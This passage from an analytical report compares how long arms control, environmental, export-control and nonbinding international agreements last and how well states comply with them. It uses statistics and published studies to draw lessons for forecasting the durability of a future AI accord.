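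## How far apart the four records are

The famous arms control and environmental treaties seemed to last almost indefinitely until the count included the CFE Treaty and the two fur seal treaties. To treat all four types the same way, the table below adds a lesser-known failure to each of the other two. It adds the five powers' talks on conventional arms exports, which collapsed in 1992, to the export-control sample and the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea to the nonbinding one. The table also counts the SALT I Interim Agreement as a failure, which lowers ten-year survival for the six treaties between Washington and Moscow from 75 percent to 68.

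| Type | Agreements | Agreement-years | Endings | Annual ending rate | Ten-year survival | Best compliance figure | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 12 | 316 | 5 | 1.6% (0.5–3.7%) | 85% (69–95%) | 50% of treaties | US government |
| Environmental | 12 | 387 | 2 | 0.5% (0.1–1.9%) | 95% (83–99%) | 96% of parties | Treaty committee |
| Export control | 5 | 166 | 2 | 1.2% (0.1–4.4%) | 89% (65–99%) | Unknown | Nobody in public |
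| Nonbinding | 5 | 143 | 2 | 1.4% (0.2–5.1%) | 87% (60–98%) | 50–66% of promises | University-based scorers |

The brackets show 95 percent intervals. Nobody outside the member governments can fill in the compliance cell for export controls, because they keep their licensing decisions confidential.

The other compliance figures cover different agreements from the survival figures beside them, so no row is the record of any actual agreement. The 50 percent for arms control covers only the six treaties between Washington and Moscow, three of which the United States formally accused Moscow of breaking. The 96 percent for environmental agreements covers only the Montreal Protocol in one year. The nonbinding figures are the shares of promises that members fully kept after the G20's Rio summit (50 percent) and the G7's Kananaskis summit (66 percent). Neither group is among the five nonbinding agreements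 in the survival count.

### Ten points in survival

Ten-year survival ranges from 85 percent for arms control agreements to 95 percent for environmental agreements, a spread of 10 percentage points. Arms control agreements are therefore three times as likely to fail within ten years, at 15 percent compared with 5 percent.

It is also well within what chance could produce. All four intervals include every value from 83 to 95 percent. Taken together, the four types had 11 endings in 1,012 agreement-years, which gives a ten-year survival of 90 percent. If that common rate applied to all of them, one would expect about 3.4 endings in arms control, 4.2 in environmental agreements, 1.8 in export control and 1.6 among the nonbinding agreements. The actual counts were 5, 2, 2 and 2. A chi-square test measures how far actual counts (*O*) stray from expected ones (*E*):

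χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* ≈ 2.0.

With four groups, chance alone gives a value at least this large more than half the time. The test is only approximate with so few endings, but the result is far from statistically significant. Even arms control and environmental agreements, the two extremes, are hard to tell apart. If both types ended at the same true rate, arms control would still account for five or more of their seven combined endings about 15 percent of the time.

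This does not show that the types are equally durable. The threefold difference in the ending rate may well be real, and it would matter a great deal if it were. Establishing it with the usual confidence would take two or three times as many agreement-years, with agreements ending at the same pace.

### Forty-six points in compliance

The spread in compliance is much wider, at 46 points, from 50 percent for arms control to 96 percent for environmental agreements. But the two percentages measure different things. The environmental figure is the share of Montreal Protocol parties that kept within their limits in a single year. The arms control figure is the share of treaties under which the United States never formally accused Moscow of a violation, and those treaties lasted 17 years on average.

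A rough conversion shows how much this could matter. Suppose a party to the Montreal Protocol has a 4 percent chance of a breach each year, independently of earlier years. Its chance of going 17 years without one is

0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50,

which is the same as the arms control figure. The real long-run figure for Montreal should be better than this, because breaches tend to recur in the same countries, as they have in North Korea. Still, much of the 46-point spread could come from comparing one year with seventeen.

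A forecaster who counted only serious breaches might still find a wide gap. The excess HFC consumption in the Montreal Protocol's open cases came to less than 0.2 percent of China's consumption, whereas the INF dispute concerned a missile of exactly the kind that the treaty banned. However, no published scale compares the seriousness of refrigerant and missile breaches.

The choice of agreement within a type has an even larger effect than the units.

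| Type | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 50%: treaties between Washington and Moscow with no US accusation | 99%: parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that the US doesn't list as violators |
| Environmental | 7%: Paris pledges submitted on time | 97%: countries that met their Kyoto targets, counting Canada as a miss |
| Export control | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nonbinding | 50%: G20 promises fully kept | 94%: G7 promises at least partly kept |

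Some of these figures are poor measures of compliance. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have never faced a close examination, and a late pledge is a mild offence. But someone could accurately quote any of these figures as the compliance record for its type of agreement. The figures span 49 points within arms control and 90 within environmental agreements, both more than the 46 points between the types. A forecaster who says that environmental treaties have better compliance than arms control treaties should therefore say which treaties they are comparing.

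### Whether the types that last longest also comply best

In the main table, environmental agreements rank first in both survival and compliance. Arms control ranks last in survival and last or tied for last in compliance, with nonbinding agreements in between. The match between the two rankings could be chance, because only three types have a compliance figure and two random orderings of three items match one time in six. The match also depends on which arms control treaty is used for the compliance figure. With the Biological Weapons Convention's 99 percent, arms control would rank first in compliance and still last in survival.

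Individual agreements don't show a simple link between compliance and survival either. The Biological Weapons Convention survived a major violation, and the Iran nuclear deal collapsed despite Iran's early compliance.

Of the six treaties between Washington and Moscow, the three that the United States accused Moscow of breaking (the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START) lasted longer than the other three, averaging 25 years compared with 9. This is probably because a longer-lasting treaty leaves more time for violations. The INF Treaty is the only one of the six that a government left over an alleged breach. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for more than a decade after Moscow admitted a violation, and left because it wanted to build missile defences.

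A good survival rate is therefore no reason to raise an estimate of compliance, or the reverse. The forecaster needs evidence for each.

### How the spread changes with the counting rules

The counting rules are partly a matter of judgement, so the table below shows how the 10-point spread in survival changes under different rules. Each row gives ten-year survival after one change to the standard rules.

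| Change | Arms control | Environmental | Export control | Nonbinding | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard rules) | 85% | 95% | 89% | 87% | 10 |
| Expiry is not a failure | 91% | 97% | 89% | 87% | 10 |
| Replacement is a failure | 80% | 95% | 89% | 76% | 19 |
| Wassenaar counts as COCOM's successor | 85% | 95% | 94% | 87% | 10 |
| Dormant agreements count as ended | 85% | 92% | 82% | 76% | 16 |
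| Export-control arrangements move to nonbinding | 85% | 95% | n/a | 88% | 10 |
| Nonbinding nuclear agreements move to arms control | 83% | 95% | 89% | 95% | 12 |
| Lesser-known failures leave the sample | 87% | 98% | 94% | 93% | 11 |

Counting replacements as failures changes the result most and nearly doubles the spread. It adds START I and the Moscow Treaty to the arms control failures, and the first two Basel accords to the nonbinding failures. This rule is right for forecasting whether an accord's original text will still apply in ten years, but not for forecasting whether cooperation will continue. The type of agreement matters about twice as much for the first forecast as for the second.

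Counting dormant agreements as ended has the next largest effect. In that row, Kyoto ends in 2020, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's gap from 1978 to 1991 counts as an ending, and the presidential nuclear initiatives end in 1992. Ending the initiatives lowers the nonbinding rate to 76 percent, but it is the most doubtful of these changes because part of the promised restraint continues. If replacements and dormancy both count as failures, the nonbinding rate drops to 63 percent and the spread grows to 29 points.

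The gap between the highest and lowest rates stays about the same if expiries aren't counted as failures. Arms control rises by 6 points, because SALT I and New START both expired without a timely successor, but nonbinding agreements then have the lowest rate, at 87 percent.

Export-control arrangements and nonbinding agreements ended at nearly the same rate, 1.2 and 1.4 percent a year, and merging the two groups gives 1.3 percent. Classifying Wassenaar under one heading or the other therefore makes little difference to the survival estimates.

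How the Iran deal, the Agreed Framework and the presidential initiatives are classified matters much more, because they are nonbinding in form but deal with arms control. Without them, the nonbinding group contains only Basel and the Helsinki Final Act, which have run for 89 agreement-years without ending, and its survival rises from 87 to 95 percent, level with the environmental treaties. Two agreements are too few to show that nonbinding agreements are durable. But the result weakens the case that nonbinding form explains the group's lower survival in the main table, since both nonbinding agreements that failed were nuclear bargains between adversaries.

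Environmental agreements rank first or tie for first under every rule in the table, while last place switches between arms control and nonbinding agreements depending on the rule. If one more nonbinding agreement had ended, the nonbinding rate would be 81 percent instead of 87, a bigger change than several of these rules make.

### Two-party treaties against treaties open to all

The arms control row averages two very different records.

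| Arms control treaties | Endings | Agreement-years | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six between Washington and Moscow | 4 | 104 | 68% (37–90%) |
| Six multilateral | 1 | 212 | 95% (77–100%) |

The gap within arms control is 27 points, nearly three times the spread between the four types. It is also less likely to be due to chance. If both groups had the same true rate, the two-party treaties would account for at least four of the five endings only about 4 percent of the time. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because the test was chosen after the difference was already obvious in the data. Including the two treaties on nuclear explosions raises the two-party rate to 80 percent and narrows the gap to 15 points, which is still more than the spread between the types.

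The multilateral arms control treaties and the environmental treaties have the same estimated survival, 95 percent. The number of parties to an AI accord may therefore predict its survival better than whether it more closely resembles an arms control or an environmental treaty.

There is a similar gap among the environmental treaties. The ten global treaties had no endings in 330 agreement-years, while the two four-party fur seal treaties had two in 57. But the fur seal treaties were included in the sample because they failed, so they are examples of the pattern rather than evidence that confirms it.

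Prominent agreements may also last longer than obscure ones of the same type. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major international organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. If the same is true of treaties, all four survival rates are somewhat too high, because the samples consist mostly of well-known agreements.

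### A larger count of organisations

A larger dataset provides a check on the hand-picked samples of five or twelve agreements. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) recorded which of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 were still alive in 2015. Each had at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. She coded an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its founding treaty expired, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years. Of the 561 organisations, 218 (39 percent) had died.

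Only 47 of those deaths came within ten years of the organisation's founding. Nearly all of the 561 were founded at least ten years before 2015, so ten-year survival was about 92 percent. This figure doesn't assume a constant death rate. The four types of agreement together come to 90 percent, or 86 percent if replacements count as failures, as they do in her data, so the hand-picked samples don't seem far off overall.

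The death rate in her data also depends on whether replaced organisations count as dead. Successors took over from 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with an existing body or were absorbed by one. If those 101 count as survivors, the share that died falls from 39 to about 21 percent. Only four of the deaths came from expiry, so her study is of little help in judging the main risk to a fixed-term accord, which is that nobody renews it.

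To compare subjects, she used a proportional hazards model. It estimates how much each feature of an organisation multiplies its rate of death, with other features held constant. A coefficient *b* in the model multiplies the rate by *e*ᵇ. She ran the model once with replacements and mergers as deaths and once with both as continued existence. Converting her coefficients gives these death rates relative to economic organisations:

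| Mandate | Replacements and mergers as deaths | Replacements and mergers as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Social | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
| Technical or scientific | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

When replacements count as survival, security organisations died about 3.5 times as often as social ones, a category that includes environmental organisations. Under the equivalent rule, arms control agreements ended 3.1 times as often as environmental agreements. Her much larger sample makes it more plausible that the difference between arms control and environmental agreements is real. The two ratios are this close partly by luck, because her security category also includes military alliances and her social category also covers education, health and human rights. When replacements count as deaths, her ratio falls to 1.8, and the difference between security and economic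 organisations is no longer statistically significant.

Her results on membership fit the gap between two-party and multilateral treaties. By 2015, 28 percent of global organisations had died, compared with 41 percent of regional ones, and organisations with more members had lower death rates, though she warns that successful organisations may simply attract more members. She also reports that European organisations were seven times as likely to die as global ones. That figure is harder to interpret and to trust than the plain percentages, because it comes from a model that holds membership rules constant, although regional organisations are restricted by nature and most global ones are open to every state. The model also estimates that restricted membership greatly lowers the risk of death.

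Survival varied at least as much by period as by subject. Of the organisations in existence at the time, 29 percent ceased to exist in the 1940s, 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s. Ten-year survival was therefore 71, 95 and 82 percent, a spread of 24 points. For a forecaster, knowing whether the next decade will resemble the 1940s or the 1980s is more useful than choosing the right type of agreement.

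However, the dataset covers organisations, which can end at different times from their treaties. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists the North Pacific Fur Seal Commission as existing from 1958 until 1988, which was four years after its treaty lapsed. An organisation has staff, a budget and a building, which could help it last after it stops being useful. Her definition also excludes two-party bodies, so the dataset has no counterpart to the treaties between Washington and Moscow.

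### Withdrawals give a different order

Counts of withdrawals might offer another check on the survival ranking. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, describe data that use one definition of exit across 534 organisations and 198 countries. The 488 exits recorded between 1914 and 2022 are the 387 withdrawals mentioned earlier and 101 suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out, usually temporarily. Withdrawals affected 90 organisations, or 17 percent.

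Even if all 90 organisations with a recorded withdrawal had later died, they would account for fewer than half of the 218 deaths that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts. The two datasets cover slightly different organisations and years, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. Most of the organisations that died must have ended without any recorded withdrawal, through a joint decision or gradual neglect.

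Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical of a general link between withdrawals and an organization's death. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death does rise with the share of members that leave. The withdrawal of a region's dominant state, however, is associated with survival, perhaps because many of these states return, often after reforms.

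Their overall totals don't separate security organisations from environmental ones, but Schmidt's data separate the two types of treaty. States had unilaterally left 8.6 percent of his environmental treaties and 3.7 percent of his multilateral security treaties, which is the opposite of the ranking by endings.

The unit also affects how Good Authority's withdrawal figure compares with the rate of roughly 0.1 percent a year for the Ottawa Convention and the Paris Agreement. Good Authority reports that withdrawals occurred in 2 percent of country-years, but a country-year covers all of a country's memberships at once. If a typical country belonged to 20 organisations, 2 percent per country-year would be about 0.1 percent per membership a year.

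### Treaty effects by policy area

No study seems to have measured compliance in the same way across all four types. The nearest substitute measures whether treaties changed the outcomes they were supposed to change. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It sorted the treaties into six policy areas: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

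Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports no measurable effect in the other five areas. Neither environmental nor security treaties therefore had a measurable effect, although their compliance figures in the main table are 46 points apart.

This doesn't contradict the Montreal Protocol's 96 percent, because a state can comply with a treaty that has little effect, as Russia did with Kyoto. A treaty can also change behaviour a good deal even if some members miss its limits.

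The synthesis compares outcomes as different as child labour and pollution by converting each result into a *z*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect in a large study and a large effect in a small one can have the same *z*-statistic, so the method is better at detecting whether an effect exists than at showing its size. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many of the treaties may lack good enough studies to show a benefit. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered the title question "Not really", which is too strong for areas where the evidence is thin.

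According to Poirier and Hoffman, treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. They call the pattern only suggestive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with more members tended to last longer. Adding governments to an AI accord could therefore raise its chance of surviving while reducing what it achieves.

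## Why the records differ so much

Arms control agreements have ended about three times as often as environmental ones, probably more because of features they tend to share, such as fewer indispensable parties and more to gain from cheating, than directly because of their subject. A forecaster who knows which features matter can look for them in the text of any new accord. Some of the difference may not be real, since outsiders examine some agreements much more closely than others.

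### One exit among two parties or 190

Suppose every member of an agreement has the same chance *r* of leaving in any year, whatever the others do. Suppose also that *k* of the members are indispensable, meaning that the agreement ends if any one of them leaves. The chance that it survives *t* years is then

exp(−*krt*).

The number of indispensable members, *k*, is 2 for a two-party treaty and may be 0 for a treaty with 190 parties. The table below uses two exit rates. The lower, 0.12 percent a year, is the Ottawa Convention's. The higher, 1 percent a year, is roughly the rate for the six treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had two withdrawals in 208 membership-years.

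| Parties | What ends the agreement | Ten-year survival at 0.12% | Ten-year survival at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either party leaves | 98% | 82% |
| 4 | Any party leaves | 95% | 67% |
| 10 | Any party leaves | 89% | 37% |
| 190 | Either of two indispensable parties leaves | 98% | 82% |
| 190 | More than half the parties leave | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If each party had a 1 percent chance of leaving each year, a treaty with 190 parties would lose about 18 of them in ten years and could continue without them, while nearly one in five two-party treaties would end. But a 190-party treaty that can't survive without two particular members is no safer than a two-party treaty. If an agreement needs every member, adding members makes it more fragile.

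The actual endings fit this arithmetic fairly well. One government's decision was enough to cause seven of the 11 endings in the comparison of the four types: those of the ABM, INF and CFE treaties, both fur seal treaties, the Iran deal and the five powers' talks on arms exports.

The number of parties doesn't explain everything, though. At the Ottawa Convention's exit rate, the expected number of withdrawals from the six treaties between Washington and Moscow would be about 0.25. There were two, and the chance of at least two at that rate is only about 3 percent. So at least one of the two governments seems to have been more willing to leave than the average member of a large treaty.

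The assumption that members decide independently is wrong too. Schmidt counts about 29 ratifications per treaty, and fewer than 1 percent of them ended in a unilateral exit. If exits had been spread evenly, about 20 percent of treaties would have lost a member this way, but only 8.6 percent did. Differences in treaty size explain part of the gap, but exits also cluster in a few treaties. For a large agreement, a wave of exits is the main danger the formula leaves out.

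Some two-party treaties have lasted a long time. The United States and Canada have managed their shared rivers and lakes under the Boundary Waters Treaty since 1910, although either could end it with a year's notice. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 outlasted three wars between India and Pakistan before India suspended it in April 2025. A two-party agreement is easy to end because it has only two parties, but one of them still has to want to end it. For a new accord, a forecaster should therefore count the governments whose exit would end it and estimate an exit rate for each.

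### Promises that states already meant to keep

Compliance rates depend heavily on which states join and what they agree to do. Suppose a share *b* of an agreement's members would have followed its rule anyway, and the agreement persuades a share *e* of the rest. The compliance rate is then

*b* + (1 − *b*)*e*.

If 90 percent of members would have followed the rule anyway and the agreement leads nobody else to follow it, compliance is 90 percent but the agreement has changed nothing. If only 20 percent would have followed it anyway and the agreement leads 80 percent of the others to do so, compliance is 84 percent. The second agreement has the lower compliance rate, even though it has changed the conduct of 64 percent of members.

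Negotiators raise *b* when they weaken a text until everyone can accept it, the problem of depth that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. Reluctant states raise *b* by staying out. Both happen in every regime type for which there is evidence. Russia met its Kyoto target without trying, the countries with the largest stocks of landmines never joined the Ottawa Convention, and G7 leaders tend to keep their least ambitious promises best.

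Selection can also make shallow agreements appear durable, because a government has little reason to leave an agreement that requires nothing of it. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) suggests that the United States may be willing to join some treaties of unlimited duration because they are so vague that they require little change. It argues that a series of short coffee agreements, which imposed export quotas, may have committed governments to more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

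The INF Treaty shows that deep agreements, which commit states to things they would not have done alone, are sometimes carried out and can last. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles under it, more than twice as many as the United States did, and both countries finished by 1991. The treaty then stayed in force for another 28 years. Its inspections were unusually intrusive for the time, so it doesn't contradict the claim that deep agreements need strong enforcement.

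If selection is important, compliance should fall as an agreement requires more, unless its members also add money, inspections or penalties. This is hard to test because governments choose all of these together. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* points out that a country wanting a demanding treaty can limit it to like-minded states, or attract more members with aid and easier exit. Demanding and undemanding treaties are therefore likely to differ in their membership and exit terms too.

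### What a cheater gains before anyone notices

The temptation to cheat depends on how large the gain is and how long it lasts. Suppose a government gains *g* each year until others discover the breach after *T* years, and then loses *c* every year because they stop cooperating. If it values next year's gains and losses at a fraction δ of this year's, cheating pays when

*g*/*c* > δ^*T* / (1 − δ^*T*).

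With δ = 0.9, the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile falls quickly as detection takes longer.

| Years until detection | Annual gain needed, as a multiple of the annual loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 1.1 |
| 17 | 0.2 |

Scientists took about six years to discover the new CFC-11 emissions. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for seventeen years when Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had broken it. With a delay that long, even a small military advantage could outweigh a large penalty.

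Late detection also harms the other parties more under security agreements than under environmental ones. A few years of secret missile production could leave a rival unable to defend itself, while a few more years of CFC-11 emissions slow the recovery of the ozone layer, damage that the whole world shares. Schmidt similarly says that in security and trade, countries that keep their promises directly lose out to the one that doesn't, whereas the harm from breaking an environmental agreement is spread widely and arrives slowly.

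He tests part of this argument by studying withdrawals from treaties. For 222 treaties, he compared how often members and non-members ratified other agreements with the departing state before and after it left. The treaty's members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state in the following seven years. Only exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. One of his cases is France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of foreign forces, which angered the other members although they had expected it. These findings support the claim that security agreements have more at stake, but they don't show that governments cheat on them more, because they concern governments that left openly.

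Trade agreements don't fit this explanation well. Schmidt groups them with security agreements because a country that lowers its tariffs is vulnerable if its partner doesn't. Yet Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties consistently had their intended effects only in trade and finance. One plausible reason is that importers notice a new tariff at once and the other government can quickly retaliate, which would mean that the speed of detection matters more than the size of the temptation to cheat.

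A government that can cheat in secret has little reason to leave an agreement. Larger gains from cheating should therefore lead to more hidden breaches of security agreements, but not necessarily more exits.

### End dates, exit clauses and precise rules

The "supreme interests" clause, which lets a government judge for itself whether it may leave, doesn't by itself explain why arms control agreements are fragile. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention have versions of this clause too, with about three months' notice, and they remain in force. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and both ended. Governments can also leave an agreement that has no such clause, as the United States did with the Iran deal.

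End dates have a clearer effect. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) studies a random sample of agreements from the UN Treaty Series on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a fixed term, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Counting every expiry as a failure therefore makes economic agreements look fragile even when they work as intended.

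Koremenos made this objection to Nyarko's study of American agreements, and the coffee agreements are her best example. In 1962 coffee exporters and importers agreed on export quotas for a limited period. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They probably could not have negotiated a permanent division, but everyone could accept a temporary one. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent. Counting each text separately would give several short-lived agreements, although the cooperation lasted about 25 years.

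She argues that states choose fixed terms when they can't predict who will gain from an agreement. Of the 234 agreements in her sample, 60 percent involved a high degree of this uncertainty, and those were more likely to have an end date. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she describes duration clauses as a form of insurance. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues instead that the choice depends significantly on the laws and institutions that already exist when negotiations begin. Both explanations could be true, and either would mean that a short term is a poor sign of how committed the parties are.

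End dates explain a moderate part of the difference among the four types. When expired agreements aren't counted as failures, the gap in ten-year survival between arms control and environmental agreements falls from 10 points to 6.

Exit clauses make it easier to leave an agreement, but they may also persuade cautious governments to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes such clauses as insurance against the other members leaving. Negotiators also seem to adapt the clauses to the problem. Helfer reports research by Koremenos and Allison Nau that found longer notice periods in agreements whose members have reasons to cheat. If those agreements later lose more members, the cause is probably those reasons to cheat rather than the long notice period.

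The wording of the main rules may matter more. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen's doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, identifies more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. It uses machine learning to label treaties by how precise their rules were, how much authority they gave to outside bodies (delegation), and how strongly they bound their members. Precision and delegation both significantly raised the likelihood of exit. Strong obligations, especially procedures for settling disputes, may have lowered it.

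A vague rule lets a government claim that it complies whatever it does, so it has less need to leave. Bang-Jensen cites Burundi's exit from the International Criminal Court as an example. The court's founding treaty was precise and gave powers to the UN Security Council, which put the government in a conflict it couldn't resolve inside the treaty. South Africa also came into conflict with the court, but decided to stay and seek a ruling on its obligations.

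The Montreal Protocol is an exception, since its limits are numerical and no member has left. Its members would lose money or trade by leaving, so precise rules may cause exits mainly when members have nothing to lose.

Countries sometimes leave treaties for reasons unrelated to treaty design. According to Helfer, the European Union demanded in the mid-2000s that countries seeking to join it leave their investment treaties with the United States. In Bang-Jensen's data, withdrawals peak in periods of global change such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan are among the countries most prone to leaving treaties, though they are also among the most committed to international cooperation. Some of their exits were from old labour conventions that restricted women's work, which countries with stronger women's rights were more likely to leave.

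A fixed-term accord will probably see few early exits but face a serious risk when its term ends. Precise rules and an independent judge would probably lead more members to leave openly, and perhaps fewer to stay and pretend to comply.

### Changing the text

Agreements can also fail because their text isn't updated as the world changes. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) examined 371 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. They measured the time until the parties first formally changed each agreement, through an amendment or a protocol, and the time from each change to the next. By the end of 2015, parties had changed 141 of the agreements (38 percent) at least once.

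A shortage of ratifications was the strongest predictor of treaty change. In the main models, the rate of change was 26 to 42 times as high when none of the original signatories had ratified as when all of them had. Few treaties differ that much, but each additional tenth of the signatories that hadn't ratified went with a rate about 40 percent higher. Treaties also changed more often when they gained new members, and those with amendment provisions changed about twice as often as those without.

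Laurens and colleagues interpret these patterns as a sign that governments learn when a treaty no longer fits its members. China and India, for example, at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money. In 1990 the parties amended it to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries soon joined. Deeper agreements also changed more often, and each extra kind of restriction raised the rate by 24 to 49 percent. This suggests that states don't use amendments mainly to fill out weak treaties.

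The CFE Treaty is an example from arms control of what can happen when an update fails. It set limits for two Cold War blocs, one of which dissolved in 1991. Its members signed a revised version in 1999, but NATO countries wouldn't ratify it until Russia removed its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023. The failed update was probably one of several reasons, since Russia's relations with NATO were getting worse anyway.

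Changing a treaty's rules can also drive members away, as happened with the whaling convention. A small group of mainly whaling nations set it up in 1946. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and that year they adopted a ban on commercial whaling. Two whaling nations later left, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2019.

It isn't clear whether adaptable agreements last longer. Laurens and colleagues deliberately exclude agreements that end or go dormant, and in their survival curves a treaty "dies" when its parties change it. The 1977 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon remains in force, although it has never changed despite new technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement also remains in force, although its members can't agree on the most important updates to its list. Adaptability may therefore affect whether an agreement still constrains anything after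 ten years more than whether it still exists.

### What happens when the United States leaves

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) lists 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an institution with at least three members. Its broad definition of withdrawal includes stopping all funding or abandoning a treaty the United States had signed but never ratified, so the 1999 rejection of the nuclear test ban counts.

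He then compared each institution in the ten years before and after the American decision, or as many of those years as the data allowed. He counted an institution as resilient only if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular meetings all held steady or increased, and as decaying if any of them declined.

| Institutions | US withdrawals | Remained resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 50 | 40 (80%) |
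| Agreements | 65 | 36 (55%) |
| All, as published | 115 | 75 (65%) |

The two subtotals add to 76, not 75, so he must have misclassified or miscounted one case. The 25-point gap between organisations and agreements is much too large for one case to matter, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. Organisations have their own staff and budgets, which fits his finding that institutions with precise and binding rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce were considerably more likely to stay resilient.

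Continued dependence on the United States lowered an institution's chance of resilience by 29 percentage points. An institution counted as dependent if cooperation made little sense without American participation, or if the United States tried to undermine it from outside. Each additional powerful state among the remaining members raised the chance of resilience by about 2.5 points.

The result for dependence calls for some caution because Heinkelmann-Wild judged dependence from newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work, some of which may have been written after the outcome was known. An institution that had already collapsed would easily seem to have depended on the United States. The paper is also a conference draft, and for withdrawals after 2009 it covers fewer than ten years of consequences.

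The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement fared differently after the US left them. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all wanted to keep the Iran deal, but American sanctions frightened their companies away from Iran, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. No other country left the Paris Agreement after the first US exit took effect in 2020. The US could use its laws to cut Iran off from much of world trade, but not to make other countries burn more coal.

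A later study by the same researcher, Heinkelmann-Wild (2025), examined 41 challenges by the first Trump administration to 24 institutions and also concluded that the institutions largely withstood them. It's too early to repeat the study for the exits announced in 2026.

Decay in these studies is much less severe than ending. UNESCO, for example, had a severe financial crisis after losing American funding but still operates. Forecasters can use 65 percent as a rough starting point for the chance that an institution keeps working normally after the United States leaves. The estimate should be lower for an accord that limits something the United States has more of than anyone else.

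### Breaches that only inspectors find

The number of recorded breaches is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that someone discovered. Suppose two treaties have 100 parties each. In one, 10 parties cheat and inspectors catch 8. In the other, which has no inspectors, 25 cheat and outsiders catch 2. The recorded compliance rates are 92 and 98 percent, so the treaty with more cheating has the better record.

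Inspections should also discourage cheating, so introducing them can either raise or lower the number of recorded breaches. If they halve the number of breaches but make each one four times as likely to be detected, recorded breaches double. If they discourage nearly all cheating, recorded breaches fall, so the record alone doesn't show how the actual amount of cheating has changed.

The four regime types differ greatly in how much information they reveal. Koremenos finds that just over half of the agreements in her sample provide for any monitoring, and some of those rely on self-reporting. International organisations formally take part in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, adds that some agreements let private groups make claims about a government's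 conduct, while others leave this to the parties or a central body. Export-control arrangements reveal the least, because their members share the relevant information only among themselves.

Detection bias can't fully explain the differences in compliance. Nearly every party to the Montreal Protocol reports its figures, yet the breach rate is only about 4 percent. Reddie also found a substantial risk of noncompliance in arms control agreements without verification, where breaches should be hardest to find.

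Better detection may shorten an agreement's life. The United States left the INF Treaty after its intelligence agencies discovered a missile it considered illegal. Had they missed it, the treaty might have lasted longer without protecting anyone. A new accord with strong inspections should therefore produce more reported breaches at first than one with weak inspections, and a forecast of reported violations has to allow for this.

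### Real differences and differences in measurement

Some of these causes change how agreements actually fare, while others mainly change how they appear in the data.

| Cause | What it mainly affects | Real or measured? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable parties | Survival | Real | Seven of 11 endings |
| Depth and selection | Compliance | Mostly measured | Kyoto and G7 promises |
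| Gains from cheating | Compliance | Real | Theory and individual cases |
| End dates | Survival | Measured if cooperation continues, real if it lapses | Koremenos |
| Precise rules and delegation | Exits by single states | Probably real | Bang-Jensen |
| Capacity to adapt | Continued usefulness | Probably real | Laurens and colleagues |
| Dependence on one power | What remains after an exit | Real | Heinkelmann-Wild |
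| Observation | Compliance | Measured | Individual cases |

Selection is hard to classify as either a real difference between agreements or a distortion in how they are measured. An agreement that requires little change may really last longer because its members have little reason to object, but its compliance rate overstates how much it changed their behavior.

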